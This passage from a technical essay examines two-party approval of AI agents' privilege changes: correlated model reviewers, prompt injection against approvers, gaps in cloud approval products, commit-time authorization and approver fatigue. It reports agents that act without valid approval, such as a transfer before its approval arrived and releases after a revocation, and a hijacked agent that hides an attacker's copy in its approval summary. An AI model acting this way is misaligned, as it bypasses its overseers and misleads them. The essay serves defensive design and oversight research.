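Pairing a leading model with a weaker one lowered the correlation to 0.07 in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, but the small open models they used were right only 66% of the time. If those error rates applied to approvals, a leading model and a small one would together pass 3.6% of bad changes, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. The mixed pair would also block 38% of good changes instead of 11%, which few companies would accept.

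Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how one statement relates to another. Their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

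Human annotators did better on the same measure, with 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favors humans because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most annotators chose, so mistakes that most of them shared weren't counted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar gap in forecasting. The errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. None of these studies tested privilege changes, and two engineers on the same team who read the same form may be less independent than strangers making forecasts.

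Prompt injection is a stronger objection than any of these figures. The studies used ordinary questions, but an attacker who plants text in the logs can write it to deceive models. If the maintenance agent requests a change because of that text, a reviewing model that reads the same text may approve it. If the reviewing model always does, one human and one model together pass 20% of bad changes, the same share as the human would alone, and two models might pass all of them.

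Someone also controls the model's instructions. If Ruth can edit them, the model's approval is in effect a second vote for Ruth.

An AI model therefore shouldn't count as one of the two approvers for a privilege change, but it can usefully have a veto. Suppose two human reviewers together pass 4% of bad changes. If a model reviews each request first and independently passes 20% of bad changes, only 0.8% get past all three. If an attacker deceives the model completely, 4% still get through, the same as without the model. The veto also blocks more good requests, bringing the total to about 14% if the model, like each human, refuses 5% of them. A company might reasonably let a model approve changes that need only one approval and are easy to reverse.

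### What current cloud products cover

Several cloud companies sell approval by more than one person, but each product protects only certain actions:

| Product | What it covers | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Multi-party Approval | Administrator roles, login and network policies, OAuth connections, AI restrictions, encryption keys | Two approvers by default, possibly including the requester |
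| AWS Multi-party approval | Access to isolated backup vaults, root certificates for payment keys | A set number from an approval team |
| Google Workspace | Login security, single sign-on, domains, calendar and group sharing, data exports | The requester and one other administrator |
| Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager | Temporary roles on projects, folders and organizations | Up to two rounds of approval, with up to five approvals in each |
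| Azure Resource Guard | Deleting backups or weakening their protection | The backup administrator and the guard's owner |

Snowflake's product became generally available in August, according to Snowflake's *Aug 4, 2026* (2026). Its list of changes that need approval is broad but concentrates on administrator roles and security settings. It omits an ordinary grant that lets one more account read the orders table, even though that grant could expose every customer's order.

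AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists supported operations for only two services, AWS Backup and AWS Payment Cryptography, which manages keys for card payments. Neither list includes creating a role or adding permissions to one. A company using the feature could therefore still give an agent administrator rights with only one person's approval.

Google Workspace has an approval gap that matters especially for agents, because they usually work through APIs, the interfaces that let programs call a service directly. Of the login and security settings, only single sign-on has a separate approval switch for changes made through an API. According to Google's announcement, data exports started through the API need no approval. An agent can therefore export data immediately, even though an administrator with the same rights who clicks "export" may have to wait for a colleague's approval. Any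 super administrator can also turn off the approval feature, and the switch for doing so is not on the list of protected settings.

Azure's Resource Guard protects against its own removal. But its owner approves a request by temporarily giving the backup administrator a role that permits every operation the guard protects. An administrator who gets the role to shorten one backup schedule could also delete backups. The guard doesn't cover actions taken directly on the original data, such as deleting the orders database.

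Privileged Access Manager comes closest to what the maintenance agent needs, because it handles role grants, lets agents request them and removes the role afterwards. The company can require two approvals and leave AI approvers turned off. The person who manages the service's settings can turn AI approvers on, so that change should also require two approvals. The service controls only the requests that go through it. Anyone who can edit a project's access policy directly can add the same role without approval, so the company has to remove that permission from the agent and from as many people as it can.

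If the orders database runs on a platform whose approval feature doesn't cover access policies, the company has to enforce two approvals elsewhere. If the company keeps the policy in a code repository, the rule that stops the agent from merging its own proposal can also require reviews from two people other than the requester. Only the deployment system should be able to change the policy in the database. Changes to the repository's review rules and to the code the deployment system runs also need two approvals.

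## Making sure the approved change is the one carried out

At 2:20 a.m. the maintenance agent finds that the ordering service is failing because its new database account, orders-app-2, isn't allowed to read the orders table. The agent proposes adding the account to the access policy. Ruth approves for the database at 2:25, and Omar, who owns the agent, approves at 2:40. At 2:41 the write reaches the database, sent either by the agent with its ten-minute token or by a separate service that applies approved changes.

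The write can still be wrong in two ways. It may differ from what Ruth and Omar approved, for example by also letting orders-app-2 read the refunds table. Or it may match, but their approval may no longer be valid. Ruth may have withdrawn hers at 2:35, or another engineer may have edited the policy at 2:30 so that access to the orders table now includes customers' addresses.

### Mismatched and stale approvals

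Both failures have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about three agent products, OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. Cursor's install dialog, for instance, showed users a command but hid its arguments. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. In OpenClaw, for example, a user's approval to run a script still worked after someone rewrote the script.

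The collection includes only published flaws that vendors have fixed, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so it shows what kinds of failure happen but not how often.

An agent can also cause a mismatch when the approval software has no flaw. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of simulated banking work, includes a run in which a manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent, a Gemini model, then found evidence for a larger sum and requested approval for $51,800. It checked the request, which was still pending, and transferred the $51,800 anyway. The manager approved the larger sum about three minutes later, so anyone who compared only the amounts after that would find that they matched.

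Even an identical call can have a different effect by the time it runs. Suppose Ruth and Omar approve read access for a group called "ordering", and somebody adds a contractor's account to the group before the call runs. The call hasn't changed, but it now gives the contractor access to every order. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes tests of this problem with 1,377 actions that real models proposed in simulated systems. When people approved the tool, the session or the call's arguments, 7.8% of the proposals had a broader and unsafe effect by the time they ran. None did when the software worked out the effect in advance, asked for approval of that effect and checked it again just before acting.

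### What the approval record must contain

A record for the agent's request could look like this:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "ap-0412",
  "requested_by": "maintenance-agent/session-0210",
  "target": "orders-database/access-policy",
  "operation": "add-reader",
  "content_sha256": "9f2c...",
  "resource_version": 7,
  "approvals": [
    { "approver": "ruth", "for": "database", "signature": "..." },
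    { "approver": "omar", "for": "agent", "signature": "..." }
  ],
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T03:10:00Z",
  "max_uses": 1
}
```

The "content_sha256" field is a digest, a short value calculated from the exact text of the change. If the agent alters one character, the digest no longer matches. Ruth and Omar each sign all the other fields, so nobody can move their signatures to another record.

| Field | What could happen without it |
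|---|---|
| Target | The agent uses the approval on the payroll database |
| Operation | An approval to add a reader also works for deleting one |
| Content digest | The agent adds a second account to the text |
| Resource version | The change lands on a policy that somebody has edited since |
| Both approvals | One person's agreement is enough |
| Expiry | Someone finds the approval next month and uses it |
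| Single use | The agent adds the account again after Ruth has removed it |

The record can also state what must stay the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of cancelling the unshipped items in an order, where the approval lists the permitted changes and requires the shipped items to remain untouched. The record can include preconditions too. In UT Austin slides on authorization, a sample approval for publishing a makeup quiz holds only if nobody has attempted the quiz and it is still unpublished.

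Some designs save the complete call when the agent asks for approval, then run the saved copy later. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes this method. The agent can't alter the saved call, so the call that runs is the one that was approved, but someone may have edited the policy it acts on in the meantime. In Vuppala's access-request design, described in Biometric Update, the service that grants access reads the approved values from the workflow record and ignores anything the agent says. It also checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the resource.

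Ruth signed the record before she withdrew her approval at 2:35, so the record can't show the withdrawal. Somebody has to look up the approval's current status, and it matters when they check.

### Checking at the moment of the write

Santos-Grueiro's rule is called commit-time authorization. When the database makes a change permanent, at least one complete and current justification must authorize exactly that change. A justification can have five parts, which for the agent's request would be:

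- **Grant:** Ruth's and Omar's approvals, neither of which they have withdrawn.
- **Premises:** the facts they relied on, such as the policy still being at version 7.
- **Dependencies:** any earlier steps that must finish first, such as a backup of the old policy.
- **Binding:** a match between the write and the target, operation and digest in the record.
- **Eligibility:** permission to use this route, which ends if someone cancels the agent's task.

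The database has to check these parts and make the change in one indivisible step. If it checks at 2:41:00 and writes a tenth of a second later, Ruth can withdraw her approval in between. A database can prevent this by locking the relevant records until it has finished both. Santos-Grueiro tested both approaches on three small services with 12 unauthorized requests. Checking the resource one last time just before the write still let nine through, including all three in which authority disappeared after the check. The services that checked and wrote in one step refused all 12.

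The word "one" in the rule also matters, as Santos-Grueiro's example of a support ticket shows. Approval 3 covers a change to the ticket at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, creating version 8. An approver grants approval 4 for version 8 but later revokes it, while approval 3 has not been revoked.

| | Is the approval still live? | Does it cover version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it covers version 7 |
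| Approval 4 | No, the approver revoked it | Yes |

A careless program asks whether any live approval exists and finds approval 3. It then asks whether the service has evidence for the current version and finds approval 4's. Both answers are yes, so the program allows the change, although no live approval covers version 8. The correct test needs two yeses in the same row:

```
Correct:  some justification J has every required part valid now
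Wrong:    every required part is valid now in some justification
```

Santos-Grueiro prevents the mix-up by giving each justification an identifier and requiring all its parts to carry it. A version of the software without this check applied the ticket change, while the complete version refused it. The paper calls this failure evidence pooling. It appeared only in cases built for the tests and not in any of the 17 advisories, but it is easy to imagine in a company where one service stores approvals and another stores versions.

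### When both approvals must cover the same version

When the rule applies to a change that requires two people, the company has to define a complete justification as one that contains both approvals. If its policy instead treats Ruth's approval as a complete justification and Omar's as another, either one is enough. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a write went through on a second approver's approval after the first had withdrawn. That was correct because one approval was sufficient in the test, but it would defeat two-party approval.

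Both approvals must also cover the same text and the same version. Suppose someone edits the policy at 2:30, between Ruth's approval and Omar's:

| What happened | Can the change go ahead? |
|---|---|
| Both approved version 7, and the policy is still at version 7 | Yes |
| Ruth approved version 7 and Omar approved version 8 | No, Ruth has to review version 8 |
| Both approved version 8, but Ruth then withdrew | No |
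| Both approved version 8, but the agent corrected the text between their approvals | No, Ruth has to review the new text |
| Ruth withdrew, and another authorized database owner approved version 8 with Omar | Yes, with the new pair |

In the second row, only Omar has considered the change that would take effect, because Ruth didn't see that the orders table now includes addresses. A program that only counts live approvals would still find two.

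Santos-Grueiro tested adding a compulsory review, issued by a separate party, to an existing policy. Old justifications without the review stopped working, and complete new ones passed without changes to the checking software. This suggests that a second required approval would fit the design, but Santos-Grueiro didn't test a rule that requires two approvals, and the result doesn't show how well two people could use one.

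The obvious cost is that each edit to the policy cancels the approvals so far. If other edits arrive at random, once every T minutes on average, the chance that none arrives in g minutes is:

```
e^(−g/T)
```

The write happens 16 minutes after Ruth's approval. If someone edits the policy once a day on average, the approvals are still valid at that point 99% of the time. If someone edits it every 15 minutes on average, that falls to 34%, and Ruth may have to approve the same line repeatedly.

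The company can reduce this problem by tracking versions of only the relevant facts, instead of the whole policy. An edit to the rules for the refunds table doesn't affect Ruth's decision about the orders table. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with harmless concurrent changes, all nine valid requests succeeded when the check covered only relevant facts, and none did when it used one counter for the whole service. But a version that covers too little would miss the contractor who joined the "ordering" group, since adding a member may not change the policy.

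### Whether agents notice that an approval has ended

An agent that noticed that Ruth had withdrawn her approval could stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to services. The instructions told each model to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through the task, the test software withdrew the approval or changed one of the facts behind it.

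In some runs the model got no signal of the change. In others it received a notice, or it had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often it completed the task with an unauthorized change when the service had no check of its own:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
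| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. A notice worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool worked well only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. The other models often didn't use it. Notices can also arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, it had sent the write together with its preparation, before a notice could reach it.

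The tasks were synthetic, and each model ran each task once per condition, so the exact rates mean little. The pattern is still convincing, and it supports telling agents when an approval has been withdrawn, but not relying on them to stop.

LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its next call. It then runs the call without checking whether anything changed during the pause. In 23 runs where something did change, LangChain applied all 28 waiting writes without valid authority. When Santos-Grueiro added one check before the tool and another inside the service, the checks blocked all 28. A more careful model would not have helped, because the models had no turn between the change and the write.

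Another experiment used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The agents were asked to fix old bugs in a software library, test their work and publish it. After an agent had read its approval to publish to production, the release service silently revoked that approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet had 12 such runs in total with a service that checked only whether the code and target had changed, and the agents published to production in all 12. In 12 matching runs with the full check, no agent published to production. Eleven published to a separately approved test site, as their instructions allowed, and one stopped. The other two models rarely finished the work even with valid approval, so their results provide little evidence about revocation.

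All the code that the three models published passed its tests, including the 12 unauthorized releases. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Santos-Grueiro revoked approvals just before the agents' first changes, and the official scorer still gave the results full credit because it checked only the final database. A company that measures its agents by completed tasks would therefore not notice these failures.

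The zeros in the protected runs are weaker evidence than they look, because the service and the program that judged the results often applied the same rule, and the service could hardly fail by that rule. The runs do show that the check works inside existing toolkits and that agents can often continue by an authorized route after a refusal.

### Separate services and the added delay

An approval service and the orders database often run separately, so the database can't lock the approval while it writes. Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, in which the approval service checks the justification and then issues a permit for that exact write. The permit works once and expires quickly, and the database uses it up in the same step as the write.

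If Ruth withdraws approval after the approval service has issued the permit, the write can still succeed until the permit expires. With a permit lifetime of τ and clocks that are each within ε of the correct time, the withdrawal takes effect after at most τ + 2ε. For a one-second permit and clocks within five milliseconds, that is 1.01 seconds. A company that needs withdrawal to work instantly has to make the permit revocable or coordinate the two services more closely.

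Very short permits can work. When cloud machines handled 16 simultaneous writes to separate targets, at least 99.69% of the writes finished before their 300-millisecond permits expired. When all 16 specified the same version of the same target, only one succeeded, because it changed the version and the other 15 no longer matched.

The complete process took 47 to 57 milliseconds, too little to notice after a 15-minute wait for Omar. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, accounted for less than one millisecond of that on average. That figure comes from comparing CommitGate with a simpler program that made the same checks, so it doesn't measure the delay from adding checks to a system that has none.

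### What the check leaves out

The guarantee holds only if the services supplying the evidence can be trusted. If the approval service signs an approval that nobody gave, or reuses an identifier, the database may accept an unauthorized change. Faking an approval is harder if the database verifies Ruth's and Omar's own signatures.

The check doesn't cover writes that bypass it, such as an administrator's direct edit to the policy, so the company also has to block those routes.

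The check also covers only the facts that someone listed. If the company forgets to list group membership, the contractor gets access even though every check passes. Refusing a write doesn't recover information that the agent has already disclosed, and an outage of the approval service can block a valid change. Santos-Grueiro supports the design with machine-checked proofs, but they concern a mathematical model that makes these same assumptions and don't prove that a particular service's code is correct.

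### Using an approval only once

Single-use tokens don't guarantee that an approved action happens only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has permission to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost on the network. The agent asks again, the issuer creates a new token for the same approval, and the agent sends another $500, even though each token worked only once, as designed.

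Agents often propose an action again when they can't tell whether it went through. One study tested three families of models on 282 risky actions and left the outcome of each action uncertain. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 46% after a timeout. An issuer that tracked only which tokens had been used gave out a new token for every repeated proposal.

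Their remedy is to record use against the approval itself, in storage that survives a crash. For one approved restart, it would work like this:

1. The issuer creates one record for the approval. If the agent asks again, it gets the same record back.
2. Before the restart, the system marks the record as "prepared" and gives the action a fixed key. If two copies of the agent try at once, only one succeeds.
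3. The system sends the restart request with that key.
4. When the service confirms the restart, the system marks the record as "committed".

If the confirmation gets lost, the system repeats step 3 with the same key. The receiving service must be idempotent, meaning that it recognizes the key and returns the earlier result without performing another restart. If the service doesn't support this, the system can limit how many attempts it authorizes but can't determine how many restarts happen.

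With an idempotent service, this method allowed no duplicates in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software at different points. Keeping the record on a central server worked as well as sending the agent a signed copy, so the permanent record matters rather than the design of the token.

For a policy change, the version number already gives some protection. The first successful write turns version 7 into version 8, so repeating the same approved write fails. A restart doesn't change the version number, so it needs the separate record. Santos-Grueiro likewise notes that commit-time authorization doesn't use up an approval unless the company's policy requires it. Restoring the approval system from an old backup could also make used approvals look unused. Xu and colleagues exclude this failure from their guarantee.

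### What the approvers must see

A signed record is of little use if Ruth and Omar misunderstood what they signed. Many coding agents write their own approval requests, so a hijacked agent can describe a harmful action as harmless. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) lists several ways to do this: writing a misleading summary, pushing the dangerous part off the screen with filler, and encoding a command so that nobody can read it.

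Weng proposes that a separate trusted program intercept the real action and use it to write the description the approver sees. The agent must not be able to draw over the display or answer the approval prompt. The program then ties the approval to a digest of the action and rejects any action that doesn't match. This borrows the principle of "what you see is what you sign" from digital signatures.

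Ensuring that the approved change is the one carried out is hard for arbitrary commands. Weng built the part of the design that describes commands and tested it on 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It let 10% pass without a warning, all through programs on its trusted list. It also marked 87% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect. A longer trusted list would reduce these false alarms but let more attacks through. Weng didn't build the protected display or the system that intercepts every action, so the results cover only one part of the design.

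Describing a change to an access policy should be easier, because a policy language has far fewer operations than a command line. The trusted program could show Ruth and Omar this:

```
TARGET         Orders database (live), access policy, version 7
ADDS           orders-app-2 may read the orders table
REMOVES        Nothing
EFFECT         One more account can read every customer's orders
REQUESTED BY   Maintenance agent; no person asked for this change
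READ BEFORE    Error log, which contains text written by customers
UNKNOWN        Who else can log in as orders-app-2
VALID UNTIL    3:10 a.m., for one use

AGENT'S EXPLANATION (NOT VERIFIED)
The ordering service cannot read its own orders.
```

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compared a display like this with the agent's own description. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent, which had been hijacked, added a hidden copy to an attacker's address. The agent's description left out the copy. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted that description, but all refused when they saw the real recipients.

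Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the trusted display. With the trusted display, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked suspicious. Excluding the refusals caused by that text, the rate was about 2%. No people took part, so we can't tell from these figures how well Ruth would do.

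It is less clear whether the display should include the agent's explanation. Including it made almost no difference to the 15 models. But Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks on that approver succeeded 54% of the time when the trusted display included the explanation and 5% of the time when it did not. Some tired people may behave like the simulated approver, so the company could reveal the explanation only after the approver has read the facts.

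The approval page must also show Ruth the same change it sends for signing. A passkey signs the data it receives but doesn't display it, so a compromised page could show one change and have Ruth sign another. Ruth wouldn't notice, and the signature would still be valid. The page therefore needs the same protection as the software that issues credentials.

Even an accurate description of one action may omit what makes it harmful. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most of the 15 production systems with approval prompts that it surveyed request approval for single commands or calls. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can see the problem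 only if they know how the agent made the file.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested displays for such cases with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Each person used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
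| Exact action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's original limits and full history added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals fell by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. Stating the combined effect may still be worthwhile because people also decided faster. For Ruth and Omar, the combined effect might be that orders-app-2 can read customers' orders and that the agent connected the same account to an outside reporting service an hour earlier.

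The volunteers weren't database administrators, and even with the best display they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. If two approvers made mistakes independently at those rates, both would approve 30% of unsafe requests with the short description and 6% with the best display. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, the figures would be 43% and 15%.

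## Keeping approval workable: delay, attention and emergencies

Ruth and Omar took 20 minutes to approve the maintenance agent's policy change while the ordering service was failing. Two-party approval also depends on both people reading each request, which gets harder as requests pile up. If the delay or the workload gets bad enough, people will look for ways to bypass the rule.

### How long two approvals take

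Suppose each approver takes ten minutes on average to respond, and that response times are independent and exponential. "Exponential" means that the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same however long the request has waited. If the company asks n people at once and needs k approvals, the average wait in minutes is:

```
10 × (1/n + 1/(n−1) + ... + 1/(n−k+1))
```

With five people, the first answer takes an average of 10/5, or 2 minutes. Four people remain, so the second takes another 10/4, or 2.5 minutes, for a total of 4.5 minutes. By the same formula, two named approvers take 15 minutes if they get the request at the same time. If Omar gets it only after Ruth has approved it, the total is 20 minutes.

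| Who must approve | Average wait | Still waiting after 5 minutes | Still waiting after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | 10 minutes | 61% | 5% |
| Two named people, both notified at once | 15 minutes | 85% | 10% |
| Two named people, one after the other | 20 minutes | 91% | 20% |
| Any two of five | 4.5 minutes | 35% | Under 0.01% |

The five-minute column matters because Hartman's broker by default denies a request that gets no answer within five minutes. If two named people must both approve and each takes ten minutes on average, that limit would deny 85% of requests, legitimate or not. The limit would have to be about 37 minutes for both people to answer 95% of requests in time. Hartman also wants an unanswered request to pass to a manager or backup, but doesn't explain how that would work if the request is denied at the same moment. A company could use two time limits,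 bringing in the backup after five minutes and denying the request after 40.

Real delays are longer because approvers are often unavailable at the same time. Suppose one request in ten arrives during a one-hour meeting that all the approvers attend. It waits an extra 30 minutes on average, which adds 3 minutes to the overall average. The wait for two named people rises from 15 minutes to 18, and the wait for any two of five rises from 4.5 to 7.5. Adding approvers doesn't shorten the extra wait if they are all in the meeting.

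Nights and holidays add more delay. If one request in twenty reaches an approver who has just gone to sleep for six hours, the average wait for approval from two named people rises from 15 minutes to about 33. Hartman would send after-hours requests to whoever is on call, but if only one person is on call, they can give only one of the two approvals.

Requests that join an ordinary work queue can wait far longer. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. The median wait rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Code review is rarely urgent, so these figures don't predict how fast an on-call engineer would answer, but they suggest that a request for a privilege change needs its own alert when it is holding up a live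 service.

While it waits, the agent should have as little access as possible. Its software can save the request's identifier, let the log and restart tokens expire, and end the session if there is no other work. After the second approval, the software starts a new session, which proves its identity and collects the ten-minute policy-change token. Renewing the old tokens through a six-hour wait would add load to the broker and give a hijacked agent six more hours of access. The agent shouldn't file the request again, because duplicates only lengthen the approvers' queue.

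### What approval rates do and don't show

Much of the evidence on approvers' attention comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

These figures measure only how often people approved requests. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Yet *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer refused 90% of the actions that overstepped the user's wishes in one set of artificial tests.

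To measure attention, researchers have to plant a bad request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who used a coding agent without knowing what the study measured. At one point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

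The testers' rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If two independent approvers each caught 17% of bad requests, 69% would get past both. If each caught 5%, 90% would get through, so a second approver adds very little when neither is reading the requests.

Anthropic published this study to justify making automated review the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so an engineer guarding a real customer database would probably do better. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

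People caught more in Hossain and colleagues' study of approval displays, where volunteers who read only a short description refused 45% of unsafe requests. But half of the requests in that study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to look for problems. Bad requests are usually rare at work, which is closer to Anthropic's test with its single planted command. Better displays also take more effort to use. Volunteers rated their workload at 43 on a 100-point scale with the most effective display and 27 with the short description.

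Yu and colleagues looked for changes in reviewers' behavior over months. Reviewers approved 30% of agents' submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 37% in the later half, and their comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. The researchers think habit explains this better than growing, justified trust, because the submissions didn't get smaller and approval of human-written code fell over the same months. But they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and better code would also attract fewer comments.

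An approver may not notice their own lapses, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from a preliminary study of 12 people who use AI. Asking Ruth whether she still reads every request may therefore not reveal much. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent operating a screen avoided more of the manipulative designs, but their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen. Omar might similarly check whether the proposed policy line is correct without asking whether the database needs a new account.

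*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. The reports suggest that some users turn off prompts when they get too many. They can't show how often review fails, because people rarely report the times it works.

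### Reducing the load on approvers

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 ran without approval inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do only limited harm. For the maintenance agent, log reads and the first two restarts likewise need no approval.

The objection to exemptions is that each one becomes standing privilege. By June, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly as broad as allowing everything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* makes the same criticism of "always allow" options, which widen what the agent may do without drawing attention to it. A permanent exemption for the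 maintenance agent should therefore need two approvals, like any other privilege change.

Software also shouldn't create exemptions based on past approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, not a lasting preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overstepping than having a person or a model approve each action. Even so, people had explicitly approved most of the overstepping actions.

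Another option is to group requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single prompts. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. When requests are grouped, approvers can miss a harmful change among nine harmless ones, and a hijacked agent can choose the other nine. Collecting requests for half an hour also adds 15 minutes to the average wait. Grouping works best for similar changes to one system, if approvers can remove single items and sign the exact list that remains.

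Rate limits protect approvers from floods of requests. Hartman suggests a cap on each agent's requests and a compulsory pause after a certain number of approvals in a row. But twenty copies of the maintenance agent, each allowed three requests an hour, can still send 60 an hour. A limit for each approver would stop that, but a hijacked agent could then use up Ruth's quota and block an urgent request from another agent. The company needs both limits, and requests should go to a fresh approver during a pause, because many genuine requests arrive together during an outage.

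Yu and colleagues suggest checking reviewers who approve long runs of requests, but a long run alone is weak evidence of inattention. If 3% of requests are bad, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still has a 40% chance of approving all of the next 30.

Test requests give more direct evidence. Hartman's version makes a harmless request look suspicious, to check whether the approver notices. This trains approvers to spot requests that look suspicious, but a competent attacker makes a harmful request look ordinary. The company should also test approvers with harmful requests that look ordinary, set up so that they cannot take effect even if approved.

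Tests add to approvers' workload, and an approver who expects them may dismiss a real attack as a drill. Results also come slowly, because it takes many tests to measure one person's detection rate precisely. If Omar catches eight of ten, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The company would learn more by pooling results across all its approvers than by ranking individuals.

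Automated review removes the most approval prompts. In the Codex sample, 720 actions needed to leave the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user faced three interruptions instead of 720. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes automated review as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions.

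However, the reviewer is a model that attackers can deceive. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It often detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The company can limit a hijacked agent's chances to reword a request by ending the session after repeated refusals. When no person is available, as would usually be the case for the maintenance agent at night, Anthropic ends the session after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

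Human approval can still be useful even though Anthropic's classifier did far better than the testers, because the testers faced mostly routine prompts, and automated review can take over most of those. At 33 seconds per request, the median time with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, an approver would spend 55 minutes a day on 100 requests. An approver with only two privilege changes a day would have time to open and check the database's current policy. Both of Anthropic's posts still recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The maintenance agent's third restart could reasonably go to an automated reviewer, while changes to the orders database's policy should stay with Ruth and Omar.

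### Proving that an approver was present

The company also has to know that the approval came from Omar, and not from malware or an agent using his browser. IBM describes a design it built with Auth0, which sells login services, and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys. It uses a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which lets a service ask a person for approval on a device separate from the one that made the request. For the policy change, it would work like this:

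1. The company's rules identify the change as high-risk and pause it.
2. The login service sends the details of the change directly to Omar's phone.
3. Omar reads the request and approves or rejects it.
4. If he approves, he taps his security key, which signs the response.
5. The approval service checks the signature and records Omar's approval.

An agent controlling Omar's laptop can't click "approve" for him because the request goes to a separate device. CIBA alone doesn't ensure that he considered the request, since someone can tap "approve" on a phone by mistake or just to stop the notifications. The key adds proof that somebody physically responded. For high-risk approvals, Hartman doesn't accept codes sent by text message or generated by an app in place of the key.

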